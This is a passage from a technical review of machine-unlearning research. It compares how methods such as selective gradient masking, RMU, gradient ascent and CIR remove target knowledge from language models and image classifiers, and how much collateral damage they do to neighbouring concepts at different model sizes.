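Most removal experiments start from a model that someone else trained, often on unreleased text. The experimenter then has to guess what the model had learned about the target, how often each fact appeared in the training data and how much other knowledge depends on the same weights. A researcher who trains a network for the experiment can control these directly. Retraining a reference network without the target also becomes practical, because a small training run takes no more compute without the target than with it. However, few of these networks have more than 300 million parameters.

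### Facts with no natural connection

Iofinova and Alistarh (2026), in *Behemoth*, trained a 31-million-parameter language model entirely on invented facts in an invented vocabulary. Each of 120,000 subjects had six attributes, comparable to a birthplace or an employer, and each attribute had one of 400 values chosen at random. Every word had a single role, so unrelated facts couldn't interfere by sharing a word. They chose the number of subjects to nearly fill the model's capacity, and the model reached 95% accuracy after seeing each fact 460 times. They trained from scratch partly because a model may store facts from early training differently from facts added later by fine-tuning, which benchmarks such as TOFU depend on.

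The first attribute was removed by training the model to give the same value for every subject, using examples from only 5% of the subjects mixed with an equal number of facts about other attributes. The change spread to nearly all subjects, but accuracy on the rest of the model's knowledge dropped to between 70% and 80%. Changing a single fact did little harm.

The attributes were independent of one another, so a model that had never learned the first one should have been at least as accurate on the other five. The damage was therefore avoidable. The model could have kept everything it had learned and output one fixed word whenever a question concerned the first attribute. Iofinova and Alistarh were surprised that training didn't produce this solution. The six attributes had nothing in common except their subjects, so similarity of meaning can't explain the damage. The shortage of capacity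 might, but all the models were the same size, and nobody has repeated the experiment with a larger model that has capacity to spare.

### Selective gradient masking

A researcher who controls training can also influence where a network stores a concept. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed a method for this, selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). It refines an idea from *Gradient Routing* (2024), using labels on the training data to decide which parts of a network may learn from each example.

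Their main model had 254 million parameters and learned from English Wikipedia. It consisted of 16 blocks, each with 32 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and an inner layer of 4,096 units, which processes each word separately. In every block, Shilov and colleagues reserved one attention head and 64 inner units for biology. The procedure then had four parts:

1. For biology articles, the model made its predictions with all its weights. The training program computed the gradients as usual, then set the gradients of all unreserved weights to zero. Only the reserved weights learned from the article.
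2. For a random 10% of the other articles, the program switched the reserved units off, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them.
3. The remaining 90% of the other articles went through ordinary training, which could change any weight. These articles represent text that nobody has labelled with confidence.
4. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero, deleting whatever the model had stored there.

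Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. Shilov and colleagues compared the result with two models trained on filtered data. One used a weak filter that left out the biology articles, so it is a good approximation to the retrained reference. The other used a strict filter that also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science, the topics most likely to contain some biology. Both models trained for as many steps as the others, with more articles on the remaining topics.

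The table shows the compute penalty for each method. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model could have reached the same loss on that topic with 38% less training compute. Negative numbers mean the model did better than an ordinary one.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and earth science | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% or 96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95% or 96% | 67% | −15% |
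| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Masking removed slightly more biology than either filter. It did little damage to knowledge of general topics such as history and culture, but far more to knowledge of the neighbouring sciences. The weak filter's 7% loss in those sciences suggests that about 7 points of the damage were unavoidable and the other 31 came from the method. One likely reason is that ordinary articles on medicine also contain biology. Training on them could change the reserved weights, so deleting those weights would also remove some knowledge of medicine.

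The 7% is an imperfect reference because the weak filter left a lot of biology in the medical articles, and masking removed more of it. When Shilov and colleagues compared training runs at equal loss on the neighbouring sciences, the masked model always had the highest loss on biology, so by that measure masking was more selective than both filters. They found the same pattern when they removed military topics instead and treated history, biography and transport as the neighbours.

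However, the full model had never learned biology well. Its compute penalty on biology was already 85% before the deletion, probably because 64 units and one head per block were too few. Much of the apparent removal was therefore a failure to learn. A looser version of the method reserved 256 units per block and also let biology articles update some shared weights. The resulting model's penalty on biology rose from 30% before deletion to 88% afterwards, which is better evidence that deletion can remove knowledge a model has learned.

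Developers can also apply masking to a finished model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) uses it on mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative sub-layers, called experts, and use only a few for each word. The method freezes all the shared weights and trains only the experts and the routers that select them. Hazardous text can update only a few designated experts, which developers can later delete.

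### Leakage from 8 to 64 million parameters

Labels are never perfect, and some target text will always slip through as ordinary text. Shilov and colleagues tested how much of it ends up in the weights that stay. They trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target, and deliberately left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. Their measure is

leakage = (Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to do equally well) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in the masked run)

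In one run, the training data included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English stories and 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was 0.965/144, or about 0.007. If a filter misses the same stories, the leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns from them in the ordinary way.

Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. The reserved block had one attention head and 64 inner units at every size, so it took up a shrinking share of the model:

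| Parameters | Width | Blocks | Share of inner units reserved | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 128 | 6 | 12.5% | 3,989 |
| 18 million | 256 | 6 | 6.3% | 9,204 |
| 34 million | 384 | 8 | 4.2% | 17,484 |
| 64 million | 512 | 12 | 3.1% | 33,120 |

Low leakage is possible because the separation reinforces itself. Once the reserved units specialise in Spanish, they contribute most to the model's predictions on any Spanish story, labelled or not, and so receive most of the weight updates. Shilov and colleagues checked this by passing test stories through a trained model with the masks switched off. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish stories produced much larger gradients in the reserved weights than in the others. *Gradient Routing* had predicted this effect and called it absorption.

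The result suggests that larger networks keep a target more separate from everything else, even when a smaller share of the network is set aside for it. But the larger models also trained for about eight times as many steps, on correspondingly more text. Even if the same number of Spanish tokens had leaked at every size, the ratio would have fallen to about an eighth, because its denominator is the number of unlabelled tokens, which grew with training. Width, depth and training all changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

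Leakage also measures how much of the target survives, not the damage to neighbouring concepts. A network could have very low leakage and still lose a neighbouring concept that had moved into the reserved units. Shilov and colleagues measured the damage to medicine, chemistry and earth science at only one model size, so their work does not show whether larger networks protect such neighbours better.

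Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They added a removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module had 10% as many parameters as the model's ordinary inner layers, so the modules grew with the model. Specialised text stayed at 1% of the amount of general text.

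To compare models of different sizes, the researchers kept the virology module and switched off the other three. They then calculated what fraction of an ordinary model's training would have given the same loss on the removed subjects. This fraction fell as the models grew, while performance on virology and general text stayed close to that of an ordinary model. Removal clearly seems to improve with size in this case.

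But models that had never seen the removed subjects showed the same trend. Roland and colleagues suggest that most of what a small model learns from any specialised text is general language, which it could have learned elsewhere. A larger model learns more that is specific to the subject, so it loses more when that subject is missing from its training. The widening gap therefore reflects what ordinary models learn at each size, and is little evidence that removal becomes more precise as models grow. Roland and colleagues also note that the larger models were still better in absolute terms at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.

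The researchers' score for general text averages over web pages, computer code and scientific papers, so damage confined to Lisp-like programming languages would barely change it. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, writes in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that some dangerous capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

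### Six models that differ in entanglement

The theory of removal predicts that removing one concept does more damage to another when the two share more of a network's internal structure. This is difficult to test in models that are already trained, because researchers usually have to compare different concepts, which also differ in many other ways. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept the concept fixed and varied the network.

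Wybitul and colleagues trained six models with the same design as the 254-million-parameter biology model. One received only ordinary training, and the others used selective gradient masking for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps. Masking served only to vary how separate the models kept biology from other knowledge. The researchers then removed biology with standard methods instead of deleting the reserved weights.

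To check that the separation had worked, they took 1,024 passages from each group of topics and averaged the final layer's output over each passage, which gave one cloud of points for biology and another for general topics. More masking moved the clouds further apart on all three measures of distance. The largest change came between 40% and 60% masking, which divided the six models into a more entangled group and a less entangled one. Biology also moved away from medicine, chemistry and earth science, about two-thirds as far as it moved from general topics.

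Each model then went through three removal methods:

- Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology while training on general text. It multiplies the push on each word by p^0.1, where p is the probability the model gives to that word, so it concentrates on what the model knows best.
- Weight divergence regularisation trains on general text and rewards the model for moving its weights far from their starting values. Its loss function contains no biology text at all. The model loses biology because nothing in the training protects it.
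- RMU scrambles the internal representation of biology text and holds that of general text in place.

None of the methods trained on the neighbouring sciences. Wybitul and colleagues tried four to six settings for each method, with five runs per setting, and compared the best trade-offs at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. They stopped training when that loss went slightly above that of a model that had never seen biology articles, so no method overshot far.

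| Removal method | Damage to general topics, most entangled model compared with least entangled models | Damage to medicine, chemistry and earth science, same comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | about 4 times as much | about 4 times as much |
| Weight divergence regularisation | about 1.3 times as much | somewhat more, within the margin of error |
| RMU | about 4 times as much | no clear difference |

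Removing biology damaged the neighbouring sciences more than general topics, as expected, since they are closer to biology and had no retain text of their own. With weighted gradient ascent, lower entanglement still cut the damage to these sciences to about a quarter. Lower entanglement had a smaller effect with weight divergence regularisation, possibly because of that method's loss function. Separating biology from the rest should help most when a method targets biology directly, whereas weight divergence regularisation acts on everything that the general text doesn't preserve.

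RMU did so little damage that its results are harder to interpret. It affected general topics about a hundred times less than weight divergence regularisation did. Wybitul and colleagues conclude that the differences on the neighbouring sciences were too small to measure, so it is unclear whether there were any.

All six models had the same width, depth and number of parameters, so size can't explain a fourfold difference in damage. Entanglement has a separate effect, so removal could do more damage in a larger model than in a smaller one if training left the target more entangled with the neighbouring concepts. Size should help to the extent that it reduces entanglement, as it did in the image classifiers of Ramasesh and colleagues, where the overlap between classes fell as the networks grew.

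Wybitul and colleagues caution that they could not change entanglement alone. They changed the training procedure, which may also have altered other properties of the models, such as localisation, the storage of a concept in a small and specific set of weights. Masking was designed to produce localisation, and a removal method might do less damage because it has fewer weights to change.

The models probably also differed in how much biology they knew. In the experiments of Shilov and colleagues, a model trained with masking throughout was poor at biology even before the deletion. A 0.4 increase in loss doesn't necessarily mean the same amount of forgetting in a model that starts with a higher loss. Even so, this is the most direct test of entanglement so far, and the effect on general topics went in the same direction for three very different methods.

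### Lost answers and surviving biographies

Matched forgetting assumes that researchers can tell how much of the target a model has lost. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested this by asking for the same facts in two ways. They trained four versions of GPT-2, with 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters, on 10,000 invented biographies like those Allen-Zhu and Li used. The training data also included questions and answers covering only half of the people. By the end of training, the models could answer questions about the other half, whose facts they had seen only in biographies, with about 80% accuracy.

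Krishnan and colleagues also made one sixth of the people appear ten times as often as the rest in the training data. They then trained the models to remove one attribute, such as the employer, for either these frequent people or an equally large group of infrequent ones. For removal, they used only questions and answers, and added ordinary training on questions about people whose information was meant to be kept. Afterwards, they tested whether each model could answer questions about the targeted people and whether it could complete their biographies, for example by continuing a sentence about where someone worked.

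In the 20-million-parameter model, gradient ascent reduced the score for answering questions about employers to below 20%, both for people who appeared frequently in the training data and for those who appeared infrequently. But the model still scored about 20 points higher at completing the frequent people's biographies than the infrequent people's. Facts it had seen more often were harder to erase, and this difference did not show up in the question scores.

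The measured damage to knowledge of people outside both the forget set and the retain set also depended on the test. The model's score for these people fell by 25% on questions but only 10% on biographies. Removal had apparently harmed its ability to answer questions more than its knowledge of the people. A study that used only questions would therefore have overestimated both the forgetting and the loss of neighbouring facts.

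The two scores for the targets moved further apart as model size increased. Larger models answered fewer of the questions but could complete more of the same people's biographies. This happened for both frequent and infrequent people, and also with SimNPO, a method related to NPO. Training the models to reply "I don't know" was an extreme case that left the biographies almost intact.

Krishnan and colleagues conclude that complete removal becomes harder as models grow, but their training settings make this less certain. The two smaller models used a learning rate of 0.0002, while the two larger ones used 0.00008 and a somewhat stronger retain term. The comparison therefore varies the strength of the removal as well as model size, and the gentler settings could by themselves leave more of the biographies intact in the larger models.

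Limited capacity is an unlikely explanation. The 10,000 biographies contain only about 500,000 bits, so all four models had room to store a fact in two forms, one that worked for questions and one that worked for biographies. Larger models may have done this more often, but the experiment included no analysis of their internals.

Krishnan and colleagues then used OLMo-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model whose pretraining text is public. They counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital, appeared close together in that text. Frequent facts appeared at least 100 times as often as infrequent ones. The researchers removed either 100 frequent or 100 infrequent facts, taken from three collections that covered capitals, book authors and assorted questions based on Wikipedia.

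For the same loss of general usefulness, the model kept answering more questions about frequent facts than about infrequent ones. Even when it stopped answering questions about frequent facts, it could still recognise the correct answer. The researchers showed it each question with its answer and asked whether the answer was true, and its score stayed above 99% of the starting value. This score fell further for infrequent facts. On the general tests, the model became worse at answering questions in its own words, but its scores on short versions of two multiple-choice exams did not fall.

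This result confirms the effect of frequency in a much larger model, but it adds no further evidence about size, because the researchers tested only one model. It also complicates comparisons between pretrained models of different sizes, because they may have been trained on different amounts of text, and the same target may have appeared a different number of times in each model's training data.

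### Suppression that looks like selectivity

These results suggest an objection to any claim that larger models lose a concept more selectively. A large model may keep the neighbouring concepts because it has also kept the target and only learned not to mention it. For example, training that changes how a model answers questions about cats can easily leave its knowledge of lynxes intact if the model also retains its knowledge of cats.

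Suppose two models each answer 20% of the questions about a target correctly after removal, and the larger one has kept more of the neighbouring concepts. After brief retraining on a few of the removed facts, the smaller model answers 35% of the questions about the other removed facts correctly, and the larger one 75%. The larger model had therefore lost less of the target despite its equal score after removal, which may explain why it kept more of the neighbouring concepts.

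An experiment by Iofinova and Alistarh shows how misleading a model's answers can be. They trained another version of their model in which the first attribute always determined the second and could be worked out from it. They then removed the first attribute by training all the weights. The model stopped giving the first attribute, but its answers about the second were almost unaffected. An evaluator who treated the second attribute as a neighbouring concept would have reported excellent selectivity, even though anyone could still work out the removed attribute from the second.

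Restricting the training to a small adapter removed more of the second attribute, even though the adapter changed the weights in a more limited way. A smaller change to the weights therefore does not guarantee a more selective result.

Relearning tests give similar results for removal after training. In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues also used RMU on an ordinary model and then tried to restore its knowledge of biology. The table shows how much biology text each model needed to get back to the ordinary model's loss.

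| Model | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The RMU model recovered about seven times as fast as a model trained without most of the biology text, so it must have kept much of its biology knowledge. The masked model recovered slowly partly because its general quality was slightly lower. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model that was equally good at general topics, it took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered model. Roland and colleagues found that fine-tuning an 800-million-parameter model also reversed most of the effect of MaxEnt, a method that trains a finished model to spread its predictions widely on the target text.

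The objection applies to results such as those of Di Gennaro and colleagues, who removed invented facts from models of several sizes. Before removal, larger models could reproduce more of the target text. Afterwards, target scores were similar at every size, while general usefulness was higher in the larger models, which Di Gennaro and colleagues interpret as a better trade-off. The target scores came from the models' answers, including answers to reworded questions, so they can detect a model that has merely stopped responding to one wording, but not knowledge that a little retraining would bring back.

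Suppression sometimes improves with model size, however. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) measured how much removed knowledge different prompts could recover from models of several sizes. For facts about Harry Potter, prompts recovered less from larger models, with correlations of −0.92 and −0.96 between size and recovery under two removal methods. For facts about politicians, recovery increased with size under one of those methods, with a correlation of +0.87. That method trains a model on text in which other details replace the true ones. It had little effect on the largest model, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, where recall fell only from 55.5% to 50.6%. Gradient ascent with a penalty on other changes reduced recall in the same model to 29.4%.

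The effect of size on suppression seems to depend on the target and the method. None of the experiments that varied size measured all three things needed to determine this effect: the model's answers about the target, how quickly it relearns the target, and the damage to closely related concepts. Without the relearning test, a large model that has removed a concept cleanly can score the same as one that has only hidden it.

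## How far the damage spreads at a fixed model size

Experiments on a single model can show how damage changes with distance from the target concept, which comparisons between model sizes have mostly not measured. Researchers test the model on subjects ranging from close relatives of the target to unrelated ones. Most of these experiments use pretrained language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so almost none include a reference model retrained without the target.

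### A hundred forget sets from Wikipedia

*PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) took its forget sets from Wikipedia, which most language models have already seen in pretraining. A separate model turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. A clustering program used the embeddings to sort the passages into ten subjects, and Su and colleagues drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each subject. They removed each set from a fresh copy of the model, then measured perplexity on the forget set, on other passages about the same subject, and on passages about the other nine subjects.

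With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, average perplexity rose to 5.2 times its starting value on the forget set, 3.8 times on the same subject and 2.4 times on other subjects. The order was the same for all three methods on both models tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, as the overlap calculation for linear regression would suggest. The fifty passages in the forget set are a negligible part of the models' training data. Retraining without them would hardly have changed the results on other subjects, so nearly all of the damage to those subjects was avoidable.

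Perplexity can rise without a model losing much knowledge, so Su and colleagues also gave the Llama models multiple-choice questions about the passages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions about | Before removal | After gradient ascent | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forget set | 61.4 | 52.1 | 9.3 |
| The same subject | 57.9 | 54.3 | 3.6 |
| Other subjects | 59.0 | 56.2 | 2.9 |

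The order is the same, but the same subject lost only 0.7 points more than the others. The target lost only 9.3 points, so most of the targeted knowledge remained, even though this removal made the model much worse at predicting text in general.

The size of the damage depended heavily on the method. Gradient ascent multiplied Qwen's perplexity on the forget set by almost 13. NPO raised forget-set perplexity by at most 65% in either model, and so did UNDIAL, which trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the target words. These two methods did less damage outside the forget set, but they also removed much less, so the raw figures don't show which method is most selective.

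Damage also varied between forget sets under the same settings. Removing some subjects did wider damage, and some subjects were damaged more when others were removed. Su and colleagues report a 2.15-fold spread between forget sets for gradient ascent on Llama, but they give the same number for the spread between the nearest and farthest layers, where it matches the averages (5.20 divided by 2.42). The figure for forget sets may therefore be a mistake, and the variation between subjects is better evidence that the choice of forget set matters.

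### Predicting the damage before removal

If the damage depends on the forget set, developers would like to estimate it before running the removal. Su and colleagues trained statistical models to predict this ratio for any pair of forget set and test set:

ρ = log(perplexity after ÷ before, on the test set) / log(perplexity after ÷ before, on the forget set)

A ratio of 0 means the test set was unharmed, and 1 means it was harmed as much as the target. The Llama averages for gradient ascent give ratios of about 0.81 for the same subject and 0.54 for other subjects. Dividing by the loss on the target makes runs with different amounts of forgetting easier to compare, though it assumes that damage and forgetting grow in proportion.

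The three predictors used 80 measurements of the two sets of text, such as their length, variety of words and distance apart, and no information from the removal. Su and colleagues trained them on 90 forget sets from nine subjects and tested them on the tenth subject. The best of the three explained between 58% and 89% of the variation in ρ, depending on the model and removal method. This range somewhat overstates how well ρ can be predicted, because nobody would know in advance which predictor would do best. For gradient ascent on Qwen, the three explained 75%, 50% and 26%.

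The most informative measurement was the distance between the average embeddings of the two sets. When predictions used only measurements of how the two averages relate, their rank correlations with the actual damage on Llama were 0.43 for gradient ascent, 0.35 for NPO and 0.60 for UNDIAL. With all 80 measurements, the correlations were 0.54, 0.56 and 0.59. Elsewhere in the paper, Su and colleagues report a correlation of at least 0.86 for UNDIAL on both models in what they describe as the same test, so the accuracy of the rankings is uncertain.

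A developer would also need many completed removals on the same model before training such a predictor. The predictor could then help the developer choose between forget sets or find subjects that need more retain data.

### Neighbours in meaning and neighbours in wording

Embeddings mainly measure similarity of meaning, but a network may process two questions alike because they are worded similarly. To compare the two kinds of similarity, Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, removed facts about ten famous people from Llama-3-8B and then tested it on three kinds of neighbouring questions. If J. K. Rowling is a target, the first kind is about people linked to her, such as the actress Emma Watson, and the second is about people in her profession, such as Mark Twain. Questions of the third kind copy the wording of those in the forget set but are about someone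 else, for example "When was Nelson Mandela born?"

To find similar wording, Chang and Lee replaced names and dates with a placeholder and counted the edits needed to turn one question into the other. They made sure the first two kinds of neighbour had different wording from the forget set. They also adjusted each removal method until it reached a similar degree of forgetting, which few other comparisons of neighbours do. The table shows the share of its starting score that each group lost. The score is the average of four measures of answer quality.

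| Removal method | Linked people | Same profession | Same wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 43% | 51% |
| NPO | 43% | 43% | 52% |
| Training to answer "I don't know" | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| Preferring "I don't know" to the true answer (DPO) | 76% | 70% | 82% |

Similarly worded questions lost the most under every method, even though they had no special connection to the targets. This is easy to explain for the last two methods, since a model that learns to answer "When was X born?" with "I don't know" may do so for any X. But gradient ascent and NPO also showed a gap of about nine points without teaching a replacement answer.

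When Chang and Lee reworded the test questions, the gap narrowed to between 2 and 9 points, so part of the damage probably affects how the model handles the exact wording. They describe the same pattern on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, but in their scores there, similarly worded questions lost less than other questions under three methods and the same amount under NPO. Each group contained only 34 questions. Wording clearly can matter as much as subject, but the evidence that it usually matters more comes from one set of ten people.

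An analysis of weight updates also suggests that wording affects how far the damage spreads. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) compared the update that removes "The capital of France is Paris" from a one-billion-parameter Llama model with the updates for other sentences. By this measure, removing the Paris fact disrupts "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly as the target. The figure for the Paris fact itself is only 54% in German, 16% in Russian and 4% in Portuguese. For facts about salt or diamonds, it is about 10%.

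These percentages measure the similarity of single updates, not the loss after a full removal. Still, they show that inside the network, a different fact in the same words can be a closer neighbour than the same fact in another language. A study that selects neighbours only by subject could miss some of the worst damage.

### Which retain data protected best

Chang and Lee then added each kind of neighbour to the training as retain data. The table gives their scores, from 0 to 1, averaged over four removal methods and two ways of using the retain data.

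| Retain data | Score on linked people | Score on same profession | Score on same wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| None | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Same profession | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Linked people | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Same wording | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

Retain data made up of similarly worded questions protected all three groups best on average. If the test questions were also used for training, that may partly explain the 0.37, but it wouldn't explain why this retain data also did best on the other two groups. Retain data about people in the same profession, the usual choice, gave almost no protection, even to questions about that profession.

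But the differences are small compared with the total damage. Even with the best retain data, every group lost more than half its starting score. Better retain data also didn't help every method equally. With NPO and ordinary training on the retain set, all three choices of retain data gave nearly the same results.

### A stable exam average and a collapse in virology

The spread of damage matters in practice when developers remove hazardous knowledge, because doctors and security engineers need knowledge close to what developers want to remove. In 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark* reported scores by subject after the early version of RMU had removed knowledge about biological weapons and cyberattacks. All scores are percentages, and guessing gives 25%.

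| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons (target) | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| Cyberattacks (target) | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| Computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |
| College biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
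| All of MMLU | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |

The drop in virology mentioned earlier reduced Zephyr's accuracy to chance. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so losing 30 points in one of them lowers a simple average by only about half a point, and the damage could hardly have shown up in the overall score.

Some of the loss in virology was probably unavoidable, because the target includes virology with both harmless and dangerous uses. But the model also did worse on introductory questions. The researchers suggest that developers could give approved users, such as virologists, the original model and everyone else the edited one. That would limit the practical harm without making the removal more selective.

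MMLU has only a few subjects near the target. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured the damage on a much finer scale in *RippleBench*. They identified 584 topics in the WMDP biology questions, found up to 1,000 Wikipedia articles near each one, and had a language model write five questions per article. For influenza B virus, the ten nearest articles include other flu viruses. Rhinoviruses appear between ranks 50 and 100, and herd immunity between 250 and 500. Articles beyond rank 500 are unrelated, such as lists of films.

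Rinberg and colleagues tested eight removal methods on Llama-3-8B. All eight did the most damage near the target. Losses were generally smaller on more distant topics, but did not disappear. With ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that knows nothing about the subject, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance, whereas gradient difference caused steep losses at every distance. Earlier work had reported only minimal losses on MMLU for the same eight methods.

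The models also did much better on questions about the nearest articles than on the original WMDP questions. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that removal suppresses particular wordings but leaves much of the underlying knowledge intact. Experts wrote the original questions and a language model wrote the others, so a difference in difficulty could explain part of the gap. If the conclusion is right, this is another case in which suppression looks like selectivity.

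### Similar pictures in an image classifier

An average can also hide damage to a few retained examples that closely resemble removed ones. To test for this, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, removed 5,000 randomly chosen pictures from the training data of an 18-layer image classifier. They then matched each one to the retained picture of the same class with the most similar representation in the network, which gave them 4,575 pictures to test separately.

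They started with a method that resets the 30% of weights most important to the removed pictures, then retrains those weights on the kept pictures. It measures importance as the absolute value of each weight times its gradient. A weight can be important to both sets, so resetting it may damage the kept pictures. To reduce this damage, they subtracted each weight's importance for the kept pictures from its importance for the removed ones, and reset only the weights where the difference was large. They also tried a weighted difference and a ratio.

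The table shows how many percentage points each network scored below a network retrained without the removed pictures. A negative number means it scored higher. The figures for the difference and ratio methods come from versions that measured importance on a sample of the kept pictures.

| How the method chose weights | Removed pictures | All kept pictures | Similar kept pictures | New pictures |
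|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance to removed pictures only | 2.70 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 2.58 |
| Difference | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Weighted difference (six versions) | 1.42 to 2.90 | 0.35 to 0.55 | 0.28 to 0.44 | 1.49 to 2.48 |
| Ratio | −3.86 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −1.16 |

The plain difference came closer than the original method to the retrained network on every measure shown. The ratio looks even better on kept pictures, but only because it removed too little. Most of the weighted versions did no better than the original method on similar pictures.

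These results don't support the idea that damage concentrates on similar pictures. The original method harmed them less than the average kept picture, and its 0.31-point loss amounts to about 14 pictures. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues suggest that pictures that closely resemble many others are easy to relearn, while unusual ones are not.

The retraining step may also explain this result. All the similar pictures were in the kept training data, so the network was trained on them again after the reset. The loss on new pictures was about five times the loss on kept ones, which fits the earlier prediction for random labels that retraining mainly protects the examples it uses. In Dolgova and Stich's couch experiment, gradient ascent without retain data did damage the kept couches far more than the average.

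### Removing only what is specific to the target

Subtracting importance scores works on whole weights, but the same weight can serve many concepts. Sondej and Yang instead try to remove the part of each update that is shared with other concepts before they apply the update. In a simple layer, the update from one word is the product of the activations a that enter the layer and the gradient g at its output, both of which are lists of numbers. If the activations for "Paris" and "Madrid" are nearly the same, removing a fact about one will also disrupt facts about the other.

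Their method, called collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), works as follows:

1. It collects the activations and gradients that the forget set produces in each layer it will edit.
2. It finds the directions these lists have most in common: their average, and then the directions along which they vary most (the principal components).
3. It subtracts the part of each a and g that lies along those directions, typically 24 components for activations and 36 for gradients.
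4. It multiplies what remains and updates the weights.

In the earlier model of cats and lions, this would mean removing the feline direction F from the update so that only C, the part specific to cats, changed. Nobody has to specify F. The method assumes that whatever many examples share is general knowledge worth keeping.

Sondej and Yang removed facts about biological weapons and cyberattacks from Llama-3.1-8B, then retrained the models on other facts from the same field to see whether the knowledge came back. They stopped each run of their own method, CIR, once the loss on general Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, but allowed a 3% rise for two older methods. Their claim of 30 times less disruption is the ratio of these two limits, not a measured difference. With the 0.1% limit, neither of the older methods lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

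A comparison from their preliminary tests is more informative because every run had the same 0.5% limit on damage to general text. The runs all used circuit breaking, which pushes the internal representations of target text away from their original directions. After the retraining attack, a model edited with circuit breaking alone answered 57.2% of the cyberattack questions correctly. Adding CIR reduced this to 43.7%, and combining CIR with a new loss function reduced it to 37.4%. The more selective updates therefore removed more knowledge that retraining did not restore.

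In 50 other runs, Sondej and Yang found that an attack could usually reverse forgetting that occurred after general loss had risen by 0.1%, but not forgetting that occurred before that point. They argue that a damaged model often fails on the target because it has lost general knowledge, which retraining on almost any related text can restore. If they are right, the damage that harms neighbouring concepts also makes the target look more thoroughly removed than it is.

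The retained-performance figures measure only general text, so they don't show how well CIR protects close neighbours. RMU had only a small effect on MMLU even though performance in virology collapsed, and a 0.1% limit on general loss could hide something similar. CIR may also suit individual facts better than whole concepts. If every example in the forget set is about cats, the examples share much of the concept "cat", which the method is designed to protect.

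### Why these results can't show an effect of size

Testing concepts at several distances from the removed one can locate damage that an average hides, and it lets researchers compare methods on the same network. In these tests, damage generally falls with distance but often doesn't reach zero. The tests don't show whether damage in a larger network would fall faster with distance or be lower overall, and the few comparisons between models change too many things at once to settle this.

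After removal, Yi-34B had lost 64% of its ability in computer security and Zephyr-7B had lost 34%, corrected for guessing, though Yi kept more of the targeted knowledge about cyberattacks. This could suggest that removal is less selective in larger models. But Rinberg and colleagues also applied ELM to a version of Yi-34B and to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and found nearly identical losses at each distance from the removed concept. They attribute this pattern to the removal method and not to the model. Neither comparison isolates the effect of size, because the models also differed in design and training data, and the second used a compressed version of Yi.

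Even models of similar size can respond very differently to the same gradient ascent settings. In one comparison, perplexity on the forget set rose about 13-fold in Qwen2.5-7B and 5-fold in Llama-3.1-8B. Such a large difference between model families could easily hide an effect of parameter count or be mistaken for one. A test of size therefore needs several models from one family, as well as matched forgetting.

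## The same removal applied to smaller and larger models

The most direct way to test the effect of size is to remove the same thing from several models in one family and compare what else they lose. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2023), Jang and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove memorised passages from GPT-Neo models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. They stopped each run when the model reproduced the passages no better than text it had not been trained on. The larger models lost little or none of their general ability, but the tests did not cover knowledge close to the removed passages.

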